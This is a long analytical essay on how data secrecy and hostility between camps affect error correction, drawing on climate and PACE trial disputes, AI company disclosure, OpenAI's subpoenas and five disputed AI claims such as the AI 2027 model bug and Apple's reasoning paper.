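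In December 2009, within weeks of the leak, the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, published records from about 1,500 stations. In June 2011 the Information Commissioner ordered the university to release data to an Oxford physicist, Jonathan Jones. The next month the university published records from more than 5,000 stations, withholding only those from 19 stations in Poland, which had refused permission. That refusal suggests that the agreements with weather services were a real obstacle as well as a convenient excuse.

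The expectation of hostile use contributed to a delay of about six years, and then the requests, the leak and the Commissioner's order brought about the release. The leak was a crime and the order was a neutral official's ruling on a polite request, so hostility doesn't explain all of this. But without the campaign, the university would have had less reason to give way.

By then another critic, the Berkeley physicist Richard Muller, had set out to recalculate the land temperature record himself. He had publicly criticized both a famous reconstruction of past temperatures and the conduct revealed by the emails. In 2010 he and his daughter Elizabeth founded Berkeley Earth, which combined public records from more than 36,000 stations, several times as many as CRU used. Some of its funding came from a foundation run by Charles Koch, an industrialist who had funded opponents of climate policy.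 Berkeley Earth found that land had warmed by about 0.9°C since the 1950s, close to the figures from CRU and two American agencies, and Muller said publicly that he had changed his mind.

Anthony Watts, who ran a popular skeptical blog, had promised to accept Berkeley Earth's result even if it proved him wrong. When it did, he rejected the result, objecting among other things that the team had analyzed 60 years of data instead of the 30 he thought appropriate. Open data and a skeptical investigator were enough to persuade Muller but not Watts. Still, the project showed that the main claim had been right and that CRU's refusals to share data had been poor evidence against it.

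### The PACE trial

The second dispute ended differently. The PACE trial tested treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, a disabling illness that many patients call ME. All 641 participants could see a specialist doctor, and one group received nothing more. A second group also received cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which addressed their beliefs about their symptoms and their fears about activity. A third also received graded exercise, which increased their activity step by step. A fourth also learned to stay within a set level of activity.

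The investigators reported in 2011 that CBT and graded exercise were moderately effective. White, Goldsmith and colleagues reported in *Recovery from chronic fatigue syndrome after treatments given in the PACE trial* (2013) that these treatments also led to more recoveries. Many patients thought the treatments were useless or harmful, and objected to any suggestion that their illness was psychological. The investigators said the results did not imply that it was.

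Patients began to ask Queen Mary University of London, which held the data, for information about the trial. According to a 2019 decision by the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the Information Commissioner, the university counted 62 requests containing more than 200 separate questions. If they all came after the first results appeared, that is roughly one request every six weeks. A single employee dealt with them.

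The university refused many of these requests as "vexatious", a legal term for an unjustified or improper use of the right to ask. In March 2015 the Information Commissioner's Office upheld its refusal of a request about when the investigators had changed their criteria for recovery (*Queen Mary University of London*, 2015). A year later it upheld the refusal of a request for results from the trial's fitness test, including the mean (Information Commissioner's Office, 2016).

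In March 2014 Alem Matthees had asked for more useful data, namely each participant's anonymized scores and treatment group. According to *Government orders release of PACE trial data*, an account by the Welsh patient group WAMES, the university first said that this would cost too much. It later argued that the scores were personal medical data, that it planned further publications and that release would put people off joining future trials. It also said that a "vocal minority" was trying to discredit the trial, and that a motivated member of that minority might work out who the participants were.

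The Information Commissioner's Office rejected these arguments in October 2015 and ordered disclosure. The university appealed, and in August 2016 the tribunal ruled against it two to one. Eliot Smith (2016), in *Tribunal orders release of PACE Trial data*, notes that Matthees had no lawyer and did not attend the hearing, while the university had lawyers and witnesses. According to *University ordered to disclose clinical trial data to a third party*, a summary by the law firm CMS, he won because the scores contained no names, sexes or ethnicities, and because identifying anyone would probably have required a medical professional to break the law, which the tribunal thought implausible.

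In its statement on the ruling, Queen Mary University of London said it had shared data with other researchers who signed a confidentiality agreement and agreed on a statistical plan beforehand. Those conditions are sensible, but they also meant that the university could choose who checked its work.

### What the PACE data showed

Matthees and six co-authors, several of them longtime critics of the trial, used the data to calculate the results as the investigators had originally said they would. Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome*, compared the outcomes under the definitions in the trial's 2007 protocol with those that the investigators had published:

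| Outcome after one year | CBT | Graded exercise | Medical care alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved, as published | 59% | 61% | 45% |
| Improved, by the protocol | 20% | 21% | 10% |
| Recovered, as published | 22% | 22% | 7% |
| Recovered, by the protocol | 7% | 4% | 3% |

The investigators lowered the physical function score required for recovery from at least 85 out of 100 in the protocol to 60 in the published paper. Patients needed a score of 65 or below to enter the trial, so someone could get slightly worse on this scale and still meet that part of the definition. Recovery also required meeting criteria for fatigue, overall health and diagnosis. Wilshire and colleagues point out that the investigators have never said when they made the change, except that it was before the analysis. The request that the university had refused as vexatious was about the timing of this change.

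Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder (2019) replied for the investigators in *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*, saying that the oversight committees had approved the changes to the main outcomes before anyone analyzed the data. They preferred their own definitions of recovery because these gave rates closer to those in other studies and to their clinical experience. They added that even by the protocol's definition, recovery was about twice as common with CBT or graded exercise as with the other two treatments, though the differences were small and not statistically significant.

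Sharpe and colleagues also objected to how Wilshire and colleagues had tested the improvement rates. A researcher who makes many comparisons will find some differences by chance, so statisticians often divide the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Wilshire and colleagues divided by the six comparisons listed in the protocol, which gives a threshold of 0.008. The p-values were 0.015 for CBT and 0.010 for graded exercise, each against medical care alone, so neither result was significant. Sharpe and colleagues thought the right number of comparisons was two, which gives a threshold of 0.025 and makes both results significant.

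Wilshire and Kindlon (2019), in *Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder fail to restore confidence*, traced the dispute to a disagreement about protocols, which the investigators saw as preliminary plans and the critics saw as contracts. The investigators have a reasonable case on the threshold, but the critics' case on recovery is much stronger than theirs, because a definition chosen in advance protects against wishful thinking in a way that clinical experience can't.

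The dispute also became much more precise once the data were out. Neither side disputed the other's arithmetic. Soon after the order to release the data, the university had posted its own calculation of improvement using the protocol's criteria, and Wilshire and colleagues got the same percentages. The two sides now disagreed only about method, which outsiders could judge. The investigators never withdrew their conclusions, but in 2021 NICE, the body that advises England's health service on treatment, stopped recommending graded exercise for the illness. NICE also had other reasons, including patients' reports of harm and the weakness of trials in which people know their treatment and rate their own health.

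### Did hostility delay the PACE data?

Researchers on the trial said they were victims of a campaign of abuse, and critics said the university exaggerated the abuse to discredit its critics. In 2016 the tribunal found that the university's expert witness had "grossly exaggerated" the activists' behavior, and that the only actual evidence before it was of someone heckling a researcher at a seminar. The 2019 panel had more evidence. The university quoted a campaigner who looked forward to "turning the screw" on the "fraudsters", and Michael Sharpe, one of the investigators, had just announced that he was leaving the field because of abuse. The panel concluded that each side's complaint had some substance.

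The 2019 case also shows how hostility can restrict data whether or not anyone is afraid. John Peters, a patient, had asked the university how many incidents of harassment it had recorded. The tribunal found him polite and sincere and rejected the university's claim that he wanted to smear researchers. It still ruled his request vexatious, partly because the figures would have proved little and partly because other people's requests and letters had already burdened the university. A campaign can therefore deprive people who behave well of goodwill and even of some legal rights.

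Matthees waited two and a half years for the data he requested. His opponents cited their view of patient activists as one reason for refusing, so hostility probably lengthened the wait. Persistent pressure also produced the disclosure, since the university showed no sign of voluntarily releasing the data to the public. As with CRU, the pressure worked because a neutral body had the power to rule on the request.

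### Refusals without a feud

Researchers often withhold data from people who aren't hostile to them. In 2005, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues asked psychologists for the data behind recent papers to study the effect of extreme values. All the authors had signed a statement that they would share data with colleagues who wanted to verify their results. *Willingness to Share Research Data* (Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar, 2011) covers 49 of these papers, from the two journals whose authors had been most willing to share. Only 21 authors had shared any data. Thirteen never answered, three refused, and twelve promised to send the data later but still hadn't six years later.

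Wicherts and colleagues then recalculated 1,148 statistical results from the numbers printed in the papers and found 49 errors. Papers whose authors had not shared their data contained about half of the results but 36 of the errors. Seven papers reported at least one result as statistically significant when it wasn't, and none of their authors had shared their data. Results that only just reached significance were also more common in the papers without shared data.

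This suggests that researchers withhold data when they suspect their results won't survive a check, which is a simpler explanation than the spiral. It fits PACE, where the published recovery rates depended on a late change of definition, but it fits CRU badly, because Berkeley Earth confirmed CRU's main result. Wicherts and colleagues also suggest an innocent explanation for their finding: careful researchers make fewer mistakes and keep their files in better order, so they can answer a request quickly.

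In their sample, 7 of the 28 papers without shared data had a serious error of the kind they looked for, compared with none of the 21 others. An opponent therefore has good reason to look harder at work whose authors won't share their data, but one who assumed that every refusal concealed such an error would have been wrong three times out of four.

Weak results and hostility may also reinforce each other. An author who is unsure of a result has more to fear from a hostile reader, who is more likely to make a small mistake sound like fraud. Measuring the effect of hostility would require comparing how often authors refuse opponents with how often they refuse strangers. Wicherts and colleagues sent every author the same neutral request, so their data don't allow that comparison.

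### What AI companies keep secret

Critics of an AI company can't use freedom-of-information laws, as Matthees did, because those laws cover public bodies. A private company can refuse a request for data without giving a reason. Most large developers release each major model with a "system card", a document that describes the model's abilities and safety test results, but the company decides what to include. Outside evaluators such as METR see more, on terms that let the company remove confidential material.

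The companies mostly give business and safety reasons for withholding information. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report gave no details of the model's size, training data or computing power, citing competition and the safety implications of such models. The release came about two weeks before the pause letter, so the public quarrel over the letter can't have caused the decision to withhold those details. More recently, Anthropic cited competitors when it removed evidence from METR's November assessment.

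What companies hide also suggests that their reasons are mainly commercial and legal. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, gave companies an average of about 40 out of 100 in 2025, down from 58 the year before, though the criteria had changed. Companies were especially secretive about their training data and computing power. Rivals would like to know about both, and authors and artists suing over copyright would like to know about the training data. A company facing such lawsuits has reason to say little about its data even if no camp in the AI debate is hostile to it.

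Security also justifies some secrecy. A full account of how a tester got a model to help design a weapon would be useful to people who want to build one. It is harder to tell how often companies cite security or competition to avoid embarrassment. The PACE case is a warning against taking such reasons on trust. Queen Mary gave several respectable reasons for withholding the trial's data, but an outsider with legal authority examined them and found them inadequate.

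Hostility is most likely to matter for results that would embarrass a company but not help its rivals, because the company could plausibly either publish or withhold them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, who it believed worked for the Chinese state, had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations, with the AI doing most of the work. This was bad news about Anthropic's own product, but LeCun responded that the company was scaring people with dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. Some security specialists complained, more usefully, that the report lacked the technical details defenders need to recognize such an attack.

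Safety advocates, by contrast, cite the same kind of report as proof that the companies are building something they can't control. A company that publishes an unfavorable result can thus expect one camp to dismiss it as propaganda and another to treat it as a confession. In theory this should make companies more reluctant to publish. But companies can also be criticized for not publishing. When xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a system card, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called this irresponsible, and xAI published a model card the following month. xAI may have planned to do so anyway, but the timing is at least consistent with public criticism having produced the disclosure, as in the British cases. However, these critics worked for competitors and were asking for something their own employers already did, which is milder pressure than a campaign against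 a company's existence.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents, were part of a court case with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop OpenAI from becoming a more conventional profit-making company. The nonprofits called the subpoenas overly broad and a form of intimidation.

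One was Encode, a small group that works on AI regulation. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August, one on Encode and one on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy delivered his at dinnertime. In a statement that thezvi quoted in *OpenAI #15*, he said OpenAI had asked for all his private communications about SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblowers at large AI companies. The Midas Project, the watchdog group run by Johnston, who later studied the backlash against AI safety, received a nearly identical demand. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, it covered the group's communications with journalists, among others.

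Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had sided with Musk early in the case and that OpenAI wanted to know about possible conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He also said that using a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure. In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, Calvin responds to such suspicions by saying that OpenAI seemed unable to believe that Encode's staff "actually care about this".

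It was fair for OpenAI to ask whether Musk was paying for the criticism, and critics later asked a similar question about METR's donors. OpenAI could have answered it by requesting records of Musk's donations. But it also asked for all messages about a state transparency bill, which had much less to do with a lawsuit over OpenAI's corporate structure, and this gave the nonprofits reason to think that OpenAI was looking for something else. Even Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

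The case resembles the PACE dispute, except that here the more powerful side demanded the documents. Queen Mary thought patients were using information requests to harass its researchers, while the patients thought they were holding a powerful institution to account. OpenAI thought it was uncovering a rival's hidden influence, while the nonprofits felt harassed. People who receive a demand for documents seem to find it hostile whatever its purpose. The burden was very different, though, because Queen Mary had lawyers and could refuse and appeal, while a nonprofit with a few employees has to find the money to respond to one of the richest companies in the world.

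The subpoenas didn't silence Calvin for long. He told his story once California's governor had signed SB 53, and said he had kept quiet until then so as not to distract from the bill. The subpoenas' effect on other people is unknown. Groups that expect such demands may write down less about how they reached their conclusions, or avoid criticizing companies that can afford to sue. Either would make the groups' own errors harder to find, without anyone noticing the change.

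### Legal protection for outside testers

People who test AI models without the company's permission face a more direct risk. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) examined the policies of seven AI companies and found that the companies' terms of service, written to stop misuse, also banned much of what a safety tester has to do, such as trying to make a model produce harmful text. A tester could lose her account or, in principle, be sued. One of Longpre's co-authors, the artist Reid Southen, had lost his account with the image company Midjourney more than once while showing that its model could reproduce frames from well-known films.

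Longpre and colleagues proposed two commitments. In a legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue anyone who does research in good faith and follows rules on reporting their findings. In a technical safe harbor, it promises not to suspend their accounts. The second is harder to put into practice because a researcher trying to extract bomb-making instructions looks the same as a criminal doing so. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let independent bodies such as universities vet researchers, or at least give suspended researchers a proper appeal.

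Third-party vetting would help with hostility in particular, because a researcher who has attacked a company depends on its goodwill to get into its own access program. A university could admit her on the quality of her proposal. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 follow-up by Longpre and colleagues, added proposals for standard flaw-report forms and a system for sending the reports to every affected company, since a trick that works on one model often works on others.

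In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the law against bypassing digital locks, reasoning that researchers' main problem was AI companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators who meet certain conditions. The code is voluntary, and how much it protects evaluators depends on how each company interprets those conditions.

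Safe harbors protect people who already have access to a model. They don't oblige a company to reveal its training data, the models it uses internally or the evidence behind its own safety claims. METR needed permission to see these things, and companies keep most of them secret for reasons that have little to do with how testers behave.

### Measuring the effect of hostility in AI

No study has measured how much of the secrecy in AI comes from hostility and how much from commerce, law or security. The evidence suggests that hostility has little effect on what companies withhold about how they build models. It does not show whether hostility has more effect on what they disclose about how models fail.

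For academic researchers, a version of Wicherts's study could give a direct answer. The experimenters would pick AI papers that report tests of models and ask the authors for transcripts and scoring code. Each author would get the same polite request, randomly assigned to come from someone known for work in the author's own camp, someone from an opposing camp, or a statistician with no known views. The difference in sharing rates between the last two groups would measure the effect of being asked by an opponent. If 43% of authors share with the statistician, as in Wicherts's sample, the experiment would need about 160 authors in each group to have a good chance of detecting a drop to 28% among those asked by an opponent. The experimenters could also check the papers for errors to see whether authors with weak results are the ones who refuse opponents.

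There are too few large AI companies for such an experiment. Instead, a trusted outsider with access to the unredacted reports could sort each deletion by whether the missing passage would help a competitor, create a legal risk, enable misuse or only embarrass the company. If hostility makes companies secretive, deletions of passages that are only embarrassing should become more common after a public attack, and should increase more at the company attacked than at its rivals. Companies already know what they have deleted, so letting evaluators publish a count of deletions by type would take little extra work.

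## Five disputed claims about AI and whether each was corrected

Disputed claims are easier to study than people's reasons for withholding data, because the claim, the criticism and any correction are usually public. People who share the ethics camp's concerns spread two of the five claims here, and the safety camp, skeptics and accelerationists spread one each.

These five cases can show the step at which a correction succeeded or stalled, but not how often the field corrects its errors. Corrections can be traced through notices, exchanges of replies and sometimes news stories, but errors that nobody has noticed leave no such record. A list of well-known corrections could therefore look much the same whether critics caught nine in ten serious errors or one in ten. These claims were also unusually famous, and famous claims attract more checking.

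### Water use at a data center in Chile

Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, published in May 2025, covers many of the ethics camp's concerns, including AI companies' use of cheap labor and scarce natural resources. One chapter describes a campaign against a data center that Google wanted to build in Cerrillos, near Santiago. Hao wrote that the center could use more than 1,000 times as much water as the town's population of about 88,000.

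Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organization in Washington, read the book because people kept recommending it to him in arguments about AI and water. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (November 2025), he pointed out that Hao's figure for the town came to about 0.2 liters per resident per day, a tenth of what a person needs to drink. He guessed that someone had mistaken cubic meters (1,000 liters each) for liters.

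Hao replied in the comments under Masley's post that her figure came from the local water agency's response to a freedom-of-information request. It had seemed strange to her too, so before publication her Chilean collaborator asked the agency whether it had the units wrong. The agency never answered, so she and her collaborator asked journalists and organizations that had followed the campaign, who confirmed the number. Four fact-checkers also worked on the book, and several leading newspapers and magazines recommended it. To Masley's knowledge, nobody pointed out the mistake in the book's first six months.

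Hao (2025) published a correction on 17 December, about a month after Masley's post. The agency had given its figures in cubic meters and labeled them liters. Google's filing allowed for 169 liters per second, or 5,329,584,000 liters a year, so the ratio changed as follows:

- As published: 5,329,584,000 ÷ 5,097,946 = 1,045
- Corrected: 5,329,584,000 ÷ 5,097,946,720 = 1.045

The corrected figure for the town works out to about 159 liters per resident per day, which is plausible. Hao now writes that the data center could use more water than the town's whole population.

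Hao also corrected a sentence in her book saying that AI worldwide could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The study she cited gave that range for water withdrawn, most of which power plants return to the river or lake it came from. The study estimated that about a tenth as much would evaporate. She changed "consume" to "use" and explained that the total includes water for generating electricity.

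Hao and Masley still disagree about the 169 liters per second, which is the most that Google could have drawn. Masley expected the center to use about a fifth of that, as Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, did with a similar allowance. If he is right, the center would have used roughly a fifth as much water as the town's residents. Hao replies that experts don't agree on how far to discount the maximum for an unbuilt center, and that companies can ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, asked for 48% more at three data centers in Spain. "Could use" is accurate for a maximum, though many readers will take it as a forecast.

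Masley's post also contains an error. He converts 3.8 million liters a day into 1.767 billion liters a year, but the correct figure is about 1.39 billion. The error hardly affects his conclusion that the center would have added about 3% to demand on the wider water system, which serves some 650,000 people.

Masley's criticism was scathing but not hostile. He called the error "ridiculous" and the chapter misleading from start to finish. Still, he treated the number as a blunder rather than a lie, and when Hao corrected it he praised her at the top of his post. Others on both sides were more hostile. One commenter called Hao "ludicrously credulous" of any claim against AI, and Masley has had to deny that the industry pays him.

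It is less clear whether people who had repeated the number also corrected it. Hao had given it in an interview with Tech Policy Press, and the copies already printed still contain it. *Wired* reported the correction in an article that Undark republished. The article also cited two experts who think water use matters a great deal in dry places, even though people often exaggerate it. Google had already dropped the project Hao described, after a court told it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the local aquifer.

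Secrecy nearly prevented part of this correction. According to the same article, an Oregon city fought a newspaper for months to keep a Google data center's water use secret, and Google began publishing such figures only after that case. Without those figures, Masley would have had no real data center to compare with the Chilean plan.

### The AI 2027 timeline model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group on the safety side of the debate, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about AI becoming superintelligent. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks. Part of its appeal was the accompanying research, which included a computer model of when AI would learn to program better than people.

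*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes the model, which predicts when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions extends a trend that METR had measured in AI's "time horizon", the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. With Lifland's settings, the two versions gave median dates of 2027 and 2028. He didn't fully trust the model, and his own median was 2030.

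In June 2025 the pseudonymous physicist titotal (2025) published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* after going through the code. The most striking objection was to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. Lifland and Jurkovic each gave this curve a probability of 40% or more. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, then 3.65, and the infinite series adds up to 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. On this curve, AI therefore becomes able to do infinitely long tasks in under four years, however short the tasks it can do at the start. A Reddit user changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

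The critique also showed that a graph the forecasters had shared on social media did not come from their model. A second chart had a curve fitted to AI scores on a set of research tasks, but the simulation did not use this curve and relied on dates the forecasters had chosen by judgment.

titotal called the model "pretty bad" and "shoddy", and one sympathetic reader complained in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that the title didn't need the word "bad". But titotal had sent Lifland a draft to check for errors, and later apologized for calling one passage a falsehood after finding that a table did disclose the information. In a reply that appears below *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, Lifland conceded that the graph misrepresented the model and withdrew one argument for the accelerating curve. He and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo awarded titotal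 $500 under a program that pays people for finding mistakes.

They kept the curve, arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, so growth should speed up eventually. They also said that nobody had the data to test every important factor, and that a flawed public model was better than private guesses because others could criticize it. titotal thought that a model that couldn't be tested against past data shouldn't guide anyone's decisions.

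The exchange was friendly, but Lifland's team did not consider every point. titotal had also objected to the formula for how much AI speeds up AI research. Applied to 2022, it gave a factor of about 0.6, which would mean the first AI tools had slowed research down. Lifland replied that they hadn't looked closely at this part and probably wouldn't, since he had already revised the model.

That December, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug in this formula. Their code increased the whole factor step by step when it should have increased only the part above 1. In their example, the factor should have been 1.87 halfway to a superhuman coder, but the code gave 3.06. The bug had made the median date about nine months too early. The intended formula can never give a factor below 1, so the impossible result for 2022 that titotal had found six months earlier was a symptom of the bug.

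AI Futures Project's replacement model put full automation of coding three to five years later than their old one. *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes more of the change in their views to better modeling than to new evidence. The old model, for example, did not account for discoveries getting harder to make as research advances. Not all of this change was due to titotal, but Lifland attributed a two-year shift in his forecast that July partly to corrections to the model.

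Newspapers that reported the revision introduced new errors. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes The Guardian, The Independent and others for comparing the year the forecasters had once thought most likely with their new median. These are different statistics, so the change looked bigger than it was. Some reports also implied that the group had been confident of 2027, though none of its members had been.

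In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the speed in the AI 2027 story, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) conceded that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", partly because people disagreed so strongly about the accelerating curve, and began to use estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

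On 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The forecasters' main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI progress there was 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Less than three months earlier, even the boldest of them had given this a probability below 4%.

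The new forecast doesn't vindicate the old model, whose bug and misleading graph were mistakes whether or not superhuman coders arrive in 2027. The new forecast also depends on evidence that outsiders can't fully check. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup. It ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for this. A blogger could find the old model's faults because its code was public, but finding similar faults in the 2026 forecast may require access to Anthropic's data.

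### Apple's "Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 six Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of "reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. The researchers gave the models puzzles whose size they could increase. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks need at least 255 moves and 10 need at least 1,023.

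The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also wrote fewer steps, though they had room for more. Even giving them the solution method did not help. The Apple team concluded that these models have a fundamental limit. The skeptic Gary Marcus went further and asked in his newsletter whether the paper was a "knockout blow" for language models.

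Within a week Alex Lawsen, who worked at the safety funder Open Philanthropy, posted a reply that named Anthropic's Claude model as its first author. It made three objections:

- The models had to list every move, and the largest towers needed more text than they were allowed to write.
- In a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river, some versions had no solution. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, nobody can get everyone across under the rules, yet the Apple team had scored the models' answers as failures.
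- Models that failed to list the moves for a large tower could still write a short program that produced them.

Lawsen later said that he had meant the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes. Its point about the impossible puzzles was still correct, and anyone could confirm it mathematically. Its point about length was only partly right. At about 10 units of text per move, the models' limit of 64,000 units was enough to write out a solution for 12 disks, but they were already failing at around 8 to 10.

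A Spanish team reran both puzzles that July. Models still went wrong at about eight disks on the tower puzzle, even when the researchers removed the problem of length by letting them solve it a few moves at a time. On the river puzzle, models solved versions with more than 100 pairs once the researchers used only solvable ones, so the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty. The rerun supported the disputed result on the tower puzzle but not on the river puzzle.

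Later systems made the broader conclusion outdated. The same month, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which require proofs rather than long lists of moves. In November 2025 a team at Cognizant, a technology company, solved a 20-disk tower, which takes more than a million moves, without error. It used a small, older model, asked it for one move at a time and had several copies vote on each. The team's software did the planning, so the result doesn't refute Apple's measurement, but it shows that a system could be built to do the task despite the limit. A year after that, METR was estimating how much models of this general kind were speeding up Anthropic's research.

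The Apple researchers kept their title and main conclusion when the paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025. Marcus answered seven common objections and found none of them convincing. The main change was that other researchers came to describe the result as evidence that models make mistakes in long, exact procedures, which few people dispute, rather than as good evidence that models can't reason.

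Hostility doesn't explain much of this. The critics answered quickly, the puzzles were easy to reproduce, and company secrecy wasn't an obstacle. Each side could keep its position because "reasoning" had no agreed definition. For example, a person who loses track after 200 moves of a children's puzzle may be reasoning badly or may have lost interest.

### Jail for developers under California's SB 1047

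SB 1047 was a California bill on the safety of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, wanted the developers of these models to write and follow a plan for preventing disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. An early version required developers to certify to a state agency, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying.

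In June 2024 the startup investor Y Combinator warned in an open letter that, under the bill, developers could go to jail simply for failing to foresee how others would misuse their software. The warning spread among accelerationists and startup founders, most of whom would never have trained a model expensive enough for the bill to cover.

The bill's text does not support the claim. Perjury in California means willfully stating something one knows to be false, so a developer who honestly described a safety plan that later failed would not have committed it. Wiener made this point on 1 July in a public letter to Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in which he accused both of making inaccurate and inflammatory statements.

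The warning had some basis. The bill contained a criminal penalty, and a perjury conviction can bring up to four years in prison. California law also treats an unqualified statement of something one doesn't know to be true as equivalent to a lie, so an executive who certified a complicated safety plan without checking it might have had reason to worry. But the risk of jail came from careless certification, not from ordinary engineering mistakes, and a developer could avoid it by qualifying the statement.

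On 15 August, about two months after the warning, Wiener removed the perjury clause. This left the bill with no criminal penalties, so the claim was now plainly false. In September the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, listed it among several misrepresentations of the bill. There is no sign that Y Combinator withdrew the claim. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. We can't tell whether the fear of jail influenced him, but it wasn't among his main reasons.

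This is the hardest of the five cases to explain without bad faith or bad incentives. The bill's text was public, a lawyer could check the claim in an hour, and the accused party answered within two weeks, so ignorance of the other side's position, secrecy and an untestable question explain little. Hostility is one possible reason the claim survived, since people who thought the bill's supporters were out to destroy startups had little reason to believe Wiener's reading of it. Another is the financial interest of the bill's opponents, since a lobbying campaign that retracts an effective warning loses the use of it, even if everyone involved is civil.

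The criticism still did some good, because the vague threat of perjury was removed from the bill, but the claim itself was not corrected.

### Extinction as a distraction

Many in the ethics camp argue that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now, an argument that became prominent in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a June 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called such narratives "not constructive". Britain's House of Lords later warned that exaggerated fears of this kind must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

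For nearly two years both camps argued about this with hardly any data. Then *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reported three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States. Hoes and Gilardi had published their hypotheses and methods in advance.

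Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about catastrophic risks from AI, one about its present harms and one about its benefits. The fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but be equally well written. In the first study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The second study asked separately how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be, and the third asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

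Reading about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third could easily be chance. We would expect these ratings to fall if reading about catastrophe distracted people from present harms. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so.

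One result suggested distraction. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of comparisons, the p-value was 0.051, just above the threshold for significance. The larger third study found a small, non-significant rise of 0.11. The drop may well have been chance, but the paper's title is more confident than its text, where Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that the discussion of long-term risks did not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, which is about as much as the data support.

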